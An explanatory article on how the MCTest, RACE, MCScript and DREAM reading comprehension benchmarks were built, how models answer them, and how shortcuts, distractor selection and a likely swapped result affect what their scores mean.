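# RACE, MCTest, MCScript and DREAM: how four reading comprehension benchmarks were built and what they measure

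## The four tests and how a machine takes them

Machine reading comprehension is the branch of language technology that builds programs to answer questions about a text. To measure progress, researchers give a program passages and questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. MCTest (2013), RACE (2017), MCScript (2018) and DREAM (2019) are four benchmarks of this kind, all in English, with short texts and multiple-choice questions. Their makers wanted questions that call for inference or everyday knowledge. Later researchers found that programs can answer many of them by cruder methods, such as matching words, guessing from the options, or even working from scrambled text. What a correct answer shows about comprehension therefore depends on how the makers wrote the questions and how the program chose its answer.

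In these tests, a passage is the story, article or dialogue that the questions are about. In a short example from *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), the passage contains the sentence "The park is open from 8 am to 5 pm." The question is a sentence with a gap for the number of hours the park is open each day, and the options are eight, nine, ten and eleven. The correct answer is the one option that the dataset marks as right, here nine. The other three are wrong options, called distractors. A program earns a point for choosing nine and nothing for choosing a distractor, and its accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

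The four tests were meant to measure different skills. MCTest consists of fictional stories by crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) required at least two of the four questions on each story to draw on more than one sentence, hoping that answering would take "some inference and some form of limited reasoning". Lai and colleagues took RACE from school exams and argued that a large share of its questions needs reasoning, including two kinds that earlier large datasets lacked: choosing the best summary of a passage and working out an author's attitude.

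Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) built MCScript to test script knowledge, the commonsense knowledge of how an everyday activity such as eating in a restaurant usually goes. In one example, someone buys an oak at a garden store and plants it at home. The reader must decide whether he dug the hole with a shovel or his bare hands, though the text mentions neither. DREAM consists of dialogues from exams. According to Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019), its questions require a reader to combine several turns of a conversation, keep track of who said what, and often supply commonsense knowledge that the speakers leave out.

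| Dataset | Year | Passages | Questions | Options per question | Source | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 2013 | 660 stories (160 in MC160, 500 in MC500) | 2,640 | 4 | Crowd workers | Children of about 7 |
| RACE | 2017 | 27,933 | 97,687 | 4 | English exams in China | Middle and high school students, 12 to 18 |
| MCScript | 2018 | About 2,100 | 13,939 | 2 | Crowd workers | An imagined child listener |
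| DREAM | 2019 | 6,444 dialogues | 10,197 | 3 | English exams for Chinese learners | High school and college students, 12 to 22 |

RACE contains 7,139 passages from middle schools (RACE-M) and 20,794 from high schools (RACE-H). Its passages are the longest of the four, averaging 322 words, compared with roughly 200 for MCTest and MCScript and 86 for DREAM.

Each dataset has three portions. Researchers train a system on the training portion, choose its settings on the development portion and report its score on the test portion. RACE has 87,866 training questions, MCScript 9,731, DREAM 6,116 and MCTest 1,480. Some kinds of system need far more than 1,480 examples to learn anything.

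### Why multiple choice

Other formats were available. In their survey *Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) divide datasets by the form of the answer. In an extractive dataset such as SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the answer is a stretch of words copied from the passage. In a descriptive dataset, it is a sentence in free wording. Both are hard to grade. Two stretches of a passage may answer a question equally well, and a free answer can be right in words nobody anticipated, so researchers use formulas that measure how many words the given answer shares with the expected one. With multiple choice, the grader only has to compare two letters. Richardson and colleagues said they preferred it to essays for this reason.

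Multiple choice also allows questions whose answers can't be copied from the article. No part of an article states the author's attitude to it, and few articles contain their own best summary. Lai and colleagues also objected that when every candidate answer is copied from the passage, a program can solve many questions by searching for the right words nearby.

However, multiple-choice questions give the program the correct answer, along with one, two or three wrong ones, called distractors, that someone had to invent. Richardson and colleagues conceded that good distractors are hard to write. A clumsy one can give the answer away, which can't happen when the program has to write its own answer.

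### How each kind of system answers

The simplest system is a fixed word-counting rule with no training. Ostermann and colleagues used one that picks the option with the most words in common with the passage. Richardson and colleagues wrote a subtler one, the sliding window. It pools the words of the question with the words of one option, then moves a window along the passage, as many words long as the pool. For every word in the window that also belongs to the pool, it adds a weight:

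weight(w) = log(1 + 1/C(w))

Here C(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, so a rare word counts for more than "the". Each option gets the score of its best window position, and the method picks the option with the highest score. A second version subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance in the passage between the question's words and the option's words. All these rules are forms of lexical matching, which chooses the option whose words overlap most with the passage, without using what the words mean in context.

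The sliding window fails on the park sentence. The question's words are the same for all four options, so only the option's own word can change the score, and the sentence contains none of the words "eight", "nine", "ten" and "eleven". The scores tie, and Richardson and colleagues broke ties at random. If a programmer first converted number words to digits, "eight" would match the "8" in "8 am", and the sliding window would pick a distractor.

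A neural reader trained from scratch has no fixed rule. It starts with mostly random settings and acquires its method from the training questions. Lai and colleagues and Ostermann and colleagues both adapted one called the Stanford Attentive Reader. It represents each word as a vector, a list of 100 numbers. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, runs over the passage in both directions and produces a new vector hᵢ for each word i, coloured by the words around it. The same kind of network condenses the question into a single vector q and each option into a vector oⱼ. The reader then computes

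αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(hᵢᵀ W₁ q)  and  s = Σ αᵢ hᵢ

The softmax function turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weights αᵢ are therefore large for the passage words that fit the question best, and s is a summary of the passage tilted towards those words. A last step compares each option with the summary:

pⱼ = softmaxⱼ(oⱼᵀ W₂ s)

The model's answer is the option with the highest probability pⱼ. Training adjusts the networks and the tables of numbers W₁ and W₂ so that correct options receive more probability.

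The word vectors start from a set that other researchers had computed from other text, so the reader is not trained entirely from scratch. Even with these vectors, Lai and colleagues could not train such a reader on MCTest, which was too small. They also suspected that options like "green" and "red" have vectors too similar for the reader to tell apart. Four number words as options could well cause the same problem.

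A fine-tuned model is first pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, then trained further on a dataset's own questions. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 reworking of it, are pretrained language models that can be fine-tuned this way. The procedure for RACE in *RoBERTa* (2019) is typical. The program joins the passage, the question and one option into a single sequence, and repeats this for each of the four options. The network turns each sequence into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. The program chooses the option with the highest score. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, fed BERT in the same way on all four tests, and *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes the same arrangement for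 BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, ALBERT.

In this set-up, the network processes each option separately. For the park item, it scores "nine" and "eight" independently, and only the finished scores are compared. The RoBERTa team limited each sequence to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut the passage where it ran over, so the end of a long article could be missing.

The larger worry is that fine-tuning can teach a model the habits of the people who wrote the questions as well as how to read. Thousands of questions from one source contain information about both, and training reinforces anything that raises the score.

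A prompted model is a language model that receives the question as text, with no further training on the dataset. Researchers extract its choice in two main ways. One compares how probable the model finds the wording of each option. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this method, in some runs with a few solved examples in front of the question. A difficulty is that some phrases are probable anywhere, whatever the question. For RACE the GPT-3 team therefore scored each option by a ratio:

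score(option) = P(option | passage and question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the option after a bare prompt for an answer. An option that is probable only because it is a common phrase also has a high denominator, so it loses its advantage.

The other way is to show all the options and ask for a letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, gave the model the passage, the question, the options labelled A, B, C, etc., and the word "Answer:". They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. With this method, the model can compare the options, and each question takes one run instead of at least one per option. But it works only if the model reliably connects each letter with its option, and Robinson and colleagues found that models differ widely in how reliably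 they do this. Both methods remain in use. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that switching between them can change a model's accuracy a great deal.

A prompted model is a useful contrast to a fine-tuned one because it has not learned a dataset's patterns from the training portion, except through any solved examples in the prompt. The contrast is imperfect because the questions in RACE and DREAM come from public websites and may be in a language model's pretraining text. The GPT-3 team tried to filter benchmark questions out of the model's pretraining text but reported that a bug had let some through.

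### Chance level, shortcuts and retained share

Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25% on MCTest and RACE, 33.3% on DREAM and 50% on MCScript. A score of 50% is therefore twice chance level on RACE but no better than guessing on MCScript.

Lai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a sliding window's results on RACE with its results on a test that has ten options per question. They wrote that the scores were "not directly comparable" and instead compared the gain over random choice as a percentage of the random score. This overcorrects, because a perfect score is a gain of 100% on a test with two options, 300% with four and 900% with ten, so tests with more options look easier to improve on than they are.

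A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the skill the question was meant to test. Si and colleagues write of "artifacts" and "statistical cues" in the datasets, which make shortcuts possible. In a simple example from Richardson and colleagues, a question asks for the name of a dog, and only one of the four names offered occurs in the story. That name must be right, and a reader can find it without understanding the story.

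Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on the skill the question was meant to test. The tree-planting question was meant to test knowledge of how people plant trees, and a program that picks "a shovel" without seeing the passage may have used that knowledge. Answering a RACE question about one particular article without seeing the article would be much more suspicious.

To look for shortcuts, researchers use input ablation: they remove or scramble part of the input and see how many questions a system still answers correctly. Retained share puts the result on a common scale:

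retained share = (score on reduced input − chance) / (score on full input − chance)

Suppose a model scores 80% on both a two-option test and a four-option test. Without the passages, it scores 62% on the two-option test and 58% on the four-option test. Its retained share of above-chance accuracy is (62 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 40%, on the two-option test and (58 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 60%, on the four-option test. The four-option test therefore depends less on its passages, even though the model's raw accuracy without them is slightly lower.

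Subtracting chance corrects for guessing. Suppose a system solves a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with chance level c. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, and subtracting c leaves k(1 − c). If we divide this difference for reduced input by the one for full input on the same test, the factor (1 − c) cancels, leaving the fraction solved with reduced input over the fraction solved with full input.

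Real systems do not simply solve some questions and guess blindly on the rest. A program that can rule out two of the three distractors on every RACE question, and then picks at random between the remaining two options, scores 50% on average. Under the derivation, that score implies that it solved a third of the questions, although it guessed on all of them. The measure is also unstable when the full score is close to chance, because a difference of one or two points in the denominator then changes the share considerably. It also compares only total scores. A model trained without passages may reach its answers in ways that a model trained with them never uses, so a retained share of 60% does not mean that the full model ignored the passage on 60% of the questions it solved.

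## How the passages and questions were collected

People who write a question with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words, which helps a program that only matches words. Writing questions without seeing the passage avoids this, but some of those questions may have the same answer whatever the passage says. MCTest's workers wrote questions about their own stories. After some trials, MCScript's question writers were shown no story. RACE and DREAM took their passages and questions from exams for students of English.

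### Writing with the story in view: MCTest

For MCTest, Richardson and colleagues chose crowd workers over teachers or existing tests because they could order more stories at any time, expected more variety from many writers, and could share the results free of copyright. They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker wrote a story of 150 to 300 words, as if for a grade-school child, and four multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers paid $2.50 for each story and its questions, which took a median of 22 minutes to write.

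MCTest's stories had to be fictional so that a program could find the answers only in the text. A program can look up the location of the Taj Mahal in Wikipedia without using the passage, but it needs the story to answer that James the Turtle pulled pudding off the shelves of the grocery store. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) recommend fiction for the same reason in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*.

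This protection is weaker now than in 2013, because the stories and their answers are online and may be in a language model's pretraining text. The same is true of the questions in RACE and DREAM. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on giving psychological tests to language models, describes the same risk for established human tests. Richardson and colleagues had planned to add new stories if other researchers adopted the test.

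To keep the stories simple, the software checked each word as the worker typed against a list of about 8,000 words that a 7-year-old is likely to know. It marked any other word in red and did not accept the story until the worker replaced the word. Capitalised words were exempt so that characters could have any name. Workers could still write about spaceships or cowboys, but understanding the stories would not require knowledge of politics or technology.

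The vocabulary limit may also have made word matching more effective. In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) built an improved version of the sliding window and argued that some types of MCTest question are easy partly because the vocabulary is small. This is plausible, since a writer with few synonyms available will often repeat the story's word in the question. But the study had no stories written without the limit for comparison.

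The main defence against word matching was the requirement that at least two of the four questions need several sentences to answer. Workers marked each question as needing one sentence or several, and the software checked only that at least two were marked "multiple" before it let them submit the task.

The requirement also set no minimum distance between the sentences. James the Turtle orders 15 bags of fries, and in the next sentence he doesn't pay and heads home. One question asks what he did after he ordered the fries, and a reader needs both sentences to reach the correct answer, that he "went home without paying". The question and this answer contain 13 different words between them, so the sliding window is 13 words long, which is enough to cover the 12 words from "ordered" to "home".

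#### From hand correction to a grammar test and ten raters

Richardson and colleagues collected the 160 stories of MC160 first. They gave each worker a target school grade, from 1 to 4, and a sample story for that grade, hoping for a range of difficulty, but the stories varied little between grades. They then read every story and its questions and corrected the errors by hand. 66% of the stories needed at least one correction, mostly of grammar and occasionally of a question or an answer option.

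Hand correction would have been too expensive for a much larger collection. For the 500 stories of MC500, MCTest replaced most of the hand correction with a grammar test before the writing and a round of ratings afterwards. The grammar test had 20 sentences, half of them with a mistake such as "You're car is very old." Workers had to judge at least 80% of the sentences correctly before they could write a story. A threshold of 90% would have lengthened the work from days to many weeks.

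To evaluate the test, Richardson and colleagues collected 30 stories with it and 30 without it. They graded ten from each group blind, on a scale of 1 to 5. The stories from workers who had passed the test averaged 4.3, compared with 3.2 for the others. The test also reduced the share of stories about animals, the most common topic, from 73% to 30%. The samples were small, but both differences were statistically significant.

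At the same time, they dropped the sample story because they suspected that workers were modelling their questions on it, and offered each worker 15 random nouns as inspiration (workers used about four on average). They also added an automatic check on the answer options.

Ten other workers then read each story, answered its questions, and rated its grammar, clarity and suitability for a child. They could also mark a question as unclear. Each earned $0.15 per story, which brought the cost of a story to $4.00. Richardson and colleagues discarded the raters who answered fewer than 80% of the questions correctly, who made up about 4% of the total. One of them had answered 1,056 questions with 29% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

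They inspected 40 stories with poor ratings and removed two. They also inspected the 29 questions that at least five raters had answered wrongly or called unclear. They changed the question, the options or the story in 21 cases and found nothing to change in the other eight. The job took one person one day.

Raters answered 96.9% of the questions correctly on the repaired MC500 and 97.7% on the hand-corrected MC160, a difference that was not statistically significant. MC160's grammar was still slightly better. So the cheaper procedure worked well as a check that people could read the stories and answer the questions. It did not test whether a question marked "multiple" really needed several sentences, or whether a program could answer it by matching words. Word matching did work less well on MC500 than on MC160, but Smith and colleagues credited this to the new check on the answer options.

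Richardson and colleagues suggested a more direct remedy for future versions, which was to run existing programs while the worker is still writing to see whether a question is too easy for them. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) tried this in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, using passages from seven sources, including MCTest's stories. Workers wrote new questions for the passages, half of which were accepted as written. For the other half, workers had up to three attempts to write a question that a particular program answered incorrectly.

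On the MCTest stories, eight other models averaged 78.1% on the ordinary questions and 66.6% on those from the second procedure. People scored 89.1% and 93.6%. At least on these stories, the extra step, which the original MCTest did not have, made questions harder for models but not for people.

### Writing without seeing a text: MCScript

Ostermann and colleagues wanted questions about things a story leaves out because everybody knows them. They took their method of collecting stories from *InScript* (Modi, Anikina and colleagues, 2017), a collection of stories about ten everyday activities. Modi and colleagues had tried several instructions and chose one that asked workers to describe the activity "as if explaining it to a child", because it produced simple and explicit stories.

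Simple language was useful because it let a test focus on inference. Explicitness had a drawback, because a story that spells out every step leaves little to infer. But even careful storytellers skip some steps. More than a third of the people who wrote about flying in an aeroplane mentioned fastening the seat belt, and nobody mentioned unfastening it. MCScript needed questions about unmentioned steps like this.

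#### The three pilots

Ostermann and colleagues tried three ways of getting such questions. In the first, an internal pilot, participants read a story and wrote questions and answers about it. Too many of the results stayed close to the story's wording. Dunietz and colleagues describe the same tendency in other datasets, where people without strong guidance write simple questions that a program can answer from word cues.

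The second pilot paired the questions written for one story with a different story about the same activity. More of the questions then required inference, because the new story often lacked the relevant sentence, but most of them no longer made sense. For example, a question about an argument with the bus driver is useless for a story about a bus ride with no argument.

In the third pilot, the question writers saw only the name of an activity, such as eating in a restaurant, and no story. Their questions suited many stories about the activity without repeating the wording of any of them, and Ostermann and colleagues adopted this method. They gave no counts for the pilots, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

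#### The final procedure

The final dataset covers 110 everyday activities, which Ostermann and colleagues call scenarios. Ten came from *InScript*, 80 from other published collections, and 20 were new. The researchers gathered 20 stories for each scenario and, separately, had ten workers per scenario write 15 questions each. They asked the workers to imagine that they had told a child a story about the activity and wanted to test whether the child had understood.

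Each worker had to write three questions about time, three about people or details, three about how or why something happened, and six of any kind. The number was set high so that workers would run out of obvious questions and have to think of others. Because the workers did not know who would be in the story, they referred to the main character as "they".

Ostermann and colleagues then paired each story with 15 questions drawn at random from the same scenario. Each scenario had 150 questions (15 from each of ten workers) and 300 story-question pairs (15 for each of 20 stories), so a question was paired with two stories on average. They kept each story in one portion of the dataset, but the same question could appear in the training portion with one story and in the test portion with another, except in five scenarios that they reserved for testing. A program that has learned the usual answer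 to "How long did the shower take?" in training has an advantage when that question reappears in the test portion.

Random pairing also produced many questions that nobody could answer from the story. Five workers sorted each pair into one of four categories. The examples in the table refer to the story about the man who buys an oak and plants it in his garden. Only the question about the hole comes from the dataset, and the other three are invented.

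| Category | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | The story gives the answer | What kind of tree did they plant? | 10,160 |
| Script-based | The answer follows from commonsense knowledge | What was used to dig the hole? | 3,914 |
| Unknown | The question makes sense, but there is no way to tell | How much did the tree cost? | 9,974 |
| Unfitting | The question makes no sense for this story | Why did the neighbour refuse to help? | 3,172 |

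A pair needed three of the five votes to be placed in a category. Ostermann and colleagues dropped the pairs without such a majority, about 13% of the roughly 32,000, and all pairs in the "unknown" and "unfitting" categories, which left 14,074.

The MCScript team also cleaned the data by hand. They removed stories that read like instructions, corrected spelling, and took out questions that asked for an opinion or suggested their own answer, such as "Should you ask an adult before using a knife?" Annotators then read the whole dataset and excluded 135 questions for which they could find no suitable pair of answer options. MCScript was the basis of a 2018 SemEval competition. According to a notice to participants, *Validation of the training/development data*, the organisers also replaced "storyteller", "author", "protagonist" and similar words with "narrator".

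Of the 13,939 remaining questions, 3,827 (27.4%) are script-based, which is low for a dataset meant to test script knowledge. The question writers could not see the stories, so they could not copy the wording, but the stories still contained many of the answers because people told them as if to a child.

The sorting probably also favored questions general enough to suit almost any story about the activity, since a randomly chosen story usually won't answer a question about a particular detail, which then ends up as "unknown". Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) acknowledged in *MCScript2.0*, which describes a successor dataset, that many of the remaining questions were too general and had a standard answer regardless of the story.

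### Taking questions from exams: RACE and DREAM

Researchers had proposed standardized tests as challenges for AI long before RACE. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), an overview of a project on school science exams, gives the usual reasons: such tests are accessible and measurable, and people understand what it means to pass one. In Japan, the Todai project built systems to answer parts of the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, sometimes using questions that people had modified or annotated. It ended in 2016, partly because it was hard to build a machine that could grasp meaning broadly. A smaller project worked on the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam.

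Using standardized tests as benchmarks also had opponents. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) granted that many such tests exist, but called most of their apparent advantages minor or illusory. It asserted that no one in the field "would dream of" scoring programs by their results on the English SAT, the American college admission test. In 2017, Lai and colleagues published RACE, which scores programs by their results on English exams.

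The RACE paper criticized earlier datasets for copying answer options from the passage. It also argued that questions from crowd workers or automatic methods contained too many errors, that collection methods often skewed the range of topics, and that MCTest, though high in quality, was too small. Exams seemed to avoid these problems because teachers had written the questions carefully, the passages covered many subjects, and hundreds of thousands of questions were available online.

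Lai and colleagues downloaded 137,918 passages with 519,878 questions from three free public websites in China. About 38,000 of the passages came from middle school exams, for students of 12 to 15, and almost 100,000 from high school exams, for students of 15 to 18. Then they filtered the collection:

- They removed every question that did not have exactly four options, so that all questions would have the same form.
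- They removed passages and questions with images or tables, because a program that receives only text can't use them.
- They removed questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because their text did not reliably preserve underlining or paragraph breaks.
- They removed duplicate articles.
- One website stored its answers as images. Lai and colleagues read these with two optical character recognition programs, which turn pictures of text into characters, and removed any answer on which the two disagreed.

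Filtering left RACE with 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, about a fifth of what had been downloaded. The RACE paper does not report how much each filter removed.

The filters removed broken or unusable items but did not assess the quality of the questions. For example, checking that two programs read the same letter from an image protects against a misreading, but not against a wrong answer on the website itself. Lai and colleagues relied on the teachers for the quality of the questions.

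The word filter also removed valid reading questions, such as those about the purpose of the third paragraph or the meaning of an underlined word. RACE therefore probably has fewer questions than its source exams about how a text is organised and what words mean in context.

Sun and colleagues collected DREAM in a similar way but kept only problems with a dialogue. Their sources include China's National College Entrance Examination, the College English Test, the Public English Test and practice exams. Some of these exams test reading and others test listening.

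Sun and colleagues removed duplicates and cut every question to three answer options. They then randomly assigned 60% of the dialogues, each with all its questions, to training, 20% to development and 20% to testing.

### An English exam with a machine as the candidate

Both sets of exams were written for people, so some questions test something different when a program answers them. This is clearest with the listening exams. The DREAM files that Sun and colleagues published online store each dialogue as written turns, with no audio, so a program gets a perfect transcript, while a student has to catch and remember the words as they are spoken.

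A listening question can become much easier when it is given as a transcript. In one short item from the copy of DREAM on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, a man asks a woman whether she is free later in the evening, and she replies that she has to prepare for tomorrow's history test. The question is what she will do later, and the three options are to prepare for a maths, English or history test. A learner listening to a recording might miss the word "history", but it is the only one of the three subjects in the transcript, so a program can find the answer by matching that word, without understanding the dialogue.

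Reading exams have a less obvious version of the same problem. A 14-year-old in China already understands stories, motives and birthday parties in Chinese, so the writers of an English exam can assume that understanding and test whether the student can apply it in English. They also keep the language plain. Lai and colleagues acknowledged that RACE's vocabulary and sentence structure are simpler than those of news or Wikipedia articles.

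Sun and colleagues ran a sample of DREAM's dialogues and an equal amount of text from the television series *Friends* through a proofreading program. It found 11 spelling errors in the DREAM sample and 146 in the *Friends* transcripts. It also suggested more precise vocabulary 18 times for DREAM and three times for *Friends*. Exam writers prefer phrases like "very bad" to rarer adjectives that a learner may not know. The program rated both samples easy enough for a child of about ten.

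Questions about passages in plain language can still be hard for a machine. Sugawara and colleagues defined the difficulty of a question set as the accuracy of people minus the average accuracy of their eight models. They found that the source, length and readability of the passages had no significant effect on difficulty. The gap was 19.0 points for questions on MCTest's children's stories, 17.3 for RACE's passages and 15.5 for passages from graduate-level admission exams. The questions were all new, so these results are evidence about the passages, not the datasets' original questions. The models had also trained on RACE, which may have helped them more with some passages than others. Still, the results suggest that simple English is not the main weakness of these datasets.

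#### Whether the same score means the same thing

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make the general objection to giving machines human tests. The makers of a psychological or educational test fit it to a particular population: they try out questions on a sample of people and keep the ones that track the trait they care about. A program does not belong to that population. Sühr and colleagues describe the answer to question i with the equation

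Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on the question and ξ is the trait, for example skill in reading English. The constant αᵢ sets the general level of scores on this question, λᵢ says how strongly the score rises with the trait, and εᵢ is noise. To compare two groups by their scores, a researcher needs measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of the answers and g is the group. The equation means that candidates with the same level y of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

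The item about the history test would very likely violate invariance. λ should be well above zero among students, because better listeners catch the word more often, but close to zero among programs that can match words, because nearly all of them get the item right whatever else they can do. Checking a whole dataset for invariance would require students' answers, which neither Lai and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues published. It is also unclear whether the exams were fitted to students in the way Sühr and colleagues describe, since RACE mixes questions by many teachers from three websites.

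The scores still have some value despite this objection. Sühr and colleagues argue mainly about traits such as personality and intelligence. A personality test has no right or wrong answers, and its score means nothing without a theory behind it. A program that scores 90% on RACE has at least chosen the answer marked correct for nine out of ten questions. Lai and colleagues went further and wrote that, because experts designed the questions to test people, RACE is "a relatively accurate indicator" of how well machines comprehend text. That doesn't follow unless the questions also separate good from bad comprehension in machines.

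Exams rarely test what most people find obvious, because a question that every student answers correctly doesn't help a teacher distinguish one student from another. Dunietz and colleagues object to RACE and other exam datasets for this reason, since a machine may not understand what people find obvious. In one of their examples, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back inside. A program that can't tell whether Rover was indoors or outdoors when he barked has not understood the story, but an exam for teenagers is unlikely to reveal this because few teachers would ask the question.

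Crowd workers don't think to ask about the obvious either, according to Dunietz and colleagues. MCScript is a partial exception. Its workers had to imagine testing a child, and they did ask whether a shower took a few minutes or a few hours, and whether people cleaned the table before or after the meal.

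## How the answer options were made

A program can answer a question correctly by ruling out every distractor, without working out why the remaining option is right, so the quality of the options matters as much as the quality of the questions. The options in MCTest and MCScript had to follow set rules, while those in RACE and DREAM came from the exams.

### MCTest's rule about words from the story

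Richardson and colleagues asked their workers for "reasonable" wrong answers that used words from the story. For MC160 this was only a request, but for MC500 the software checked the options before a worker could submit the task. All four had to be different, and if the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two of the wrong answers had to appear there too.

The rule blocks questions like "What is the name of the dog?" when only one of the four names occurs in the story. If the dog is called Rex and the distractors are Max, Spot and Buddy, none of whom is in the story, the software rejects the question. The worker then has to replace at least two of the distractors with names from the story, such as those of the dog's owner and the neighbour's cat, which leaves a program that only looks for names with at least three candidates. In the story of James the Turtle, the question about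 the turtle's name meets the rule because all four options, Fries, Pudding, James and Jane, occur in the story.

Richardson and colleagues allowed correct answers that did not appear in the story so that workers could ask, for example, how many candies Susan ate, even if the story mentioned the candies a few at a time and never gave the total.

An option counted as appearing in the story if at least half of its words, rounded down, occurred there, ignoring word endings and very common words. An option with three content words therefore needed only one match. Taken literally, this definition counts every one-word option as appearing, because half of one rounds down to zero, so the rule would have no effect on options such as dogs' names. Presumably the software required at least one match. Workers who thought the check was wrong could bypass it by adding a special term to their answer.

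The rule also creates a small clue. If the correct answer appears in the story, at least three options must appear there. So when only one or two options appear, they are all distractors, and a program can eliminate them.

A bigger limitation is that the rule covers whether words occur in the story, but not where. One question asks what James pulled off the shelves in the grocery store, and the options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. All four are in the story, as the rule requires, but only "pudding" is in the sentence about the shelves, so the sliding window picks it.

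### MCScript's choice among several answers

Each worker who agreed on an MCScript question's category wrote one correct and one wrong answer, so every question had three to five of each. Ostermann and colleagues used different rules to choose among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

When a question had several correct answers to choose from, the MCScript team kept the one with the least word overlap with the story, hoping to get more questions that need inference. In one story, someone packs chicken, hotdogs and hamburgers for a picnic and prepares beans and macaroni. The correct answer to a question about what type of food they packed is "Meat, drinks and side dishes", which names none of these foods.

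The same rule did not work for distractors, because many of the wrong answers were implausible. Ostermann and colleagues instead chose the wrong answer that workers had given most often. This is a reasonable test of plausibility, since a reader might make a mistake that several people thought of independently.

To count the answers, the researchers first removed capitals, punctuation and small words such as "the", and turned number words into digits. They then merged two answers if they were identical, one contained the other, or at most three single-character changes turned one into the other. This limit is loose for short answers, since three changes can turn "car" into "bus". If no wrong answer had a majority, they chose the one that overlapped most with the story. In a final check, annotators replaced at least one option in about 11.5% of the questions.

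Under these rules, the correct answer is always the candidate that overlaps least with the story, while the distractor is a popular answer or, if there is none, the candidate that overlaps most. Overlap can therefore become a sign that an option is wrong.

#### An apparent misprint in the word-overlap result

Ostermann and colleagues tried their word-counting rule on the test set, breaking ties at random. In their results table, it scored 41.8% on text-based questions, 59.0% on script-based questions and 54.4% overall.

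These figures are inconsistent. About 73% of the questions are text-based, so the overall score should be

0.73 × 41.8 + 0.27 × 59.0 = 46.4

If the two figures change places, the total comes out right:

0.73 × 59.0 + 0.27 × 41.8 = 54.4

The conference version has the same numbers as the preprint. The problem seems to affect only this rule. For example, the team's sliding window scores 55.7% on text-based questions and 53.1% on script-based ones, which matches the overall score of 55.0% printed in the table.

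*SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Ostermann, Roth and colleagues, 2018), the report on the competition that used MCScript, provides further evidence. One entry, IUCM, also chose answers by word overlap, although it searched other stories on the same topic as well. It scored 64% on text-based questions and 54% on script-based ones, so the two figures for the simple rule are very probably swapped.

This undermines part of Ostermann and colleagues' explanation. It is still plausible that, as they said, the overall score was low because they chose correct answers with little overlap. But they also said that this choice explained the "very bad result" on text-based questions. With the figures corrected, the rule beat chance on those questions and fell below chance on the script-based ones.

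The corrected pattern is also easier to understand. The correct answer to a text-based question has to express something in the story, so even the candidate with the least overlap will often repeat a word or two. When the answer is not in the story, workers can phrase it however they like, so at least one of them is more likely to use none of the story's words.

The test portion has roughly 750 script-based questions, too many for a score of 41.8% to be due to chance. Each question has two options, so a program that chose the one with less overlap would score 58.2%. Ostermann and colleagues had tried to defeat word matching, but on the questions meant to test script knowledge they seem to have made low overlap a weak clue to the correct answer. A system could learn this clue from the training questions.

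Yes/no questions probably also lowered the overall score. They make up 29% of MCScript, and most have only "yes" and "no" as options. Neither word has much to do with the story's content, so counting overlap is of little use whichever answers the researchers select.

#### A different selection for the successor

For MCScript2.0, Ostermann and colleagues dropped the low-overlap rule and chose the most frequent correct answer, or a random one if none was clearly most frequent. They selected the distractors by adversarial filtering, a search for the wrong answers that are hardest for a particular program to recognise.

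The program was a simple classifier that used only surface features: text length, word overlap between the texts, and the presence of particular words. The procedure started with a random distractor for each question, then split the questions into two parts. It trained the classifier on one part and applied it to all the collected wrong answers in the other. Each question in the second part then received the wrong answer that the classifier was least able to distinguish from a correct one. The procedure repeated these steps with new random splits until few distractors changed.

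MCScript2.0 also used a new method for collecting questions, so a lower score on it could come from the questions or from the answer selection. To separate the two effects, Ostermann and colleagues applied the old answer selection to the new questions. TriAN, the design that won the 2018 competition, scored 80% on MCScript and 72% on MCScript2.0. With the old selection, its score on the new questions was about five points higher, or about two thirds of the difference.

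They attributed these five points to adversarial filtering. But the comparison changed the rules for both correct answers and distractors, so some of the effect may come from dropping the low-overlap rule. Either way, changing which of the workers' existing answers were used affected this model's performance more than asking new questions did.

### Distractors written by teachers

Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) did not share Lai and colleagues' trust in the teachers. In *EMBRACE*, they examined all 3,498 questions in the RACE-H test set, starting from the usual requirements of professional test writers: distractors should be wrong, distinct from one another, grammatically similar to the correct answer and about as long. They concluded that a considerable number of the questions did not meet basic requirements.

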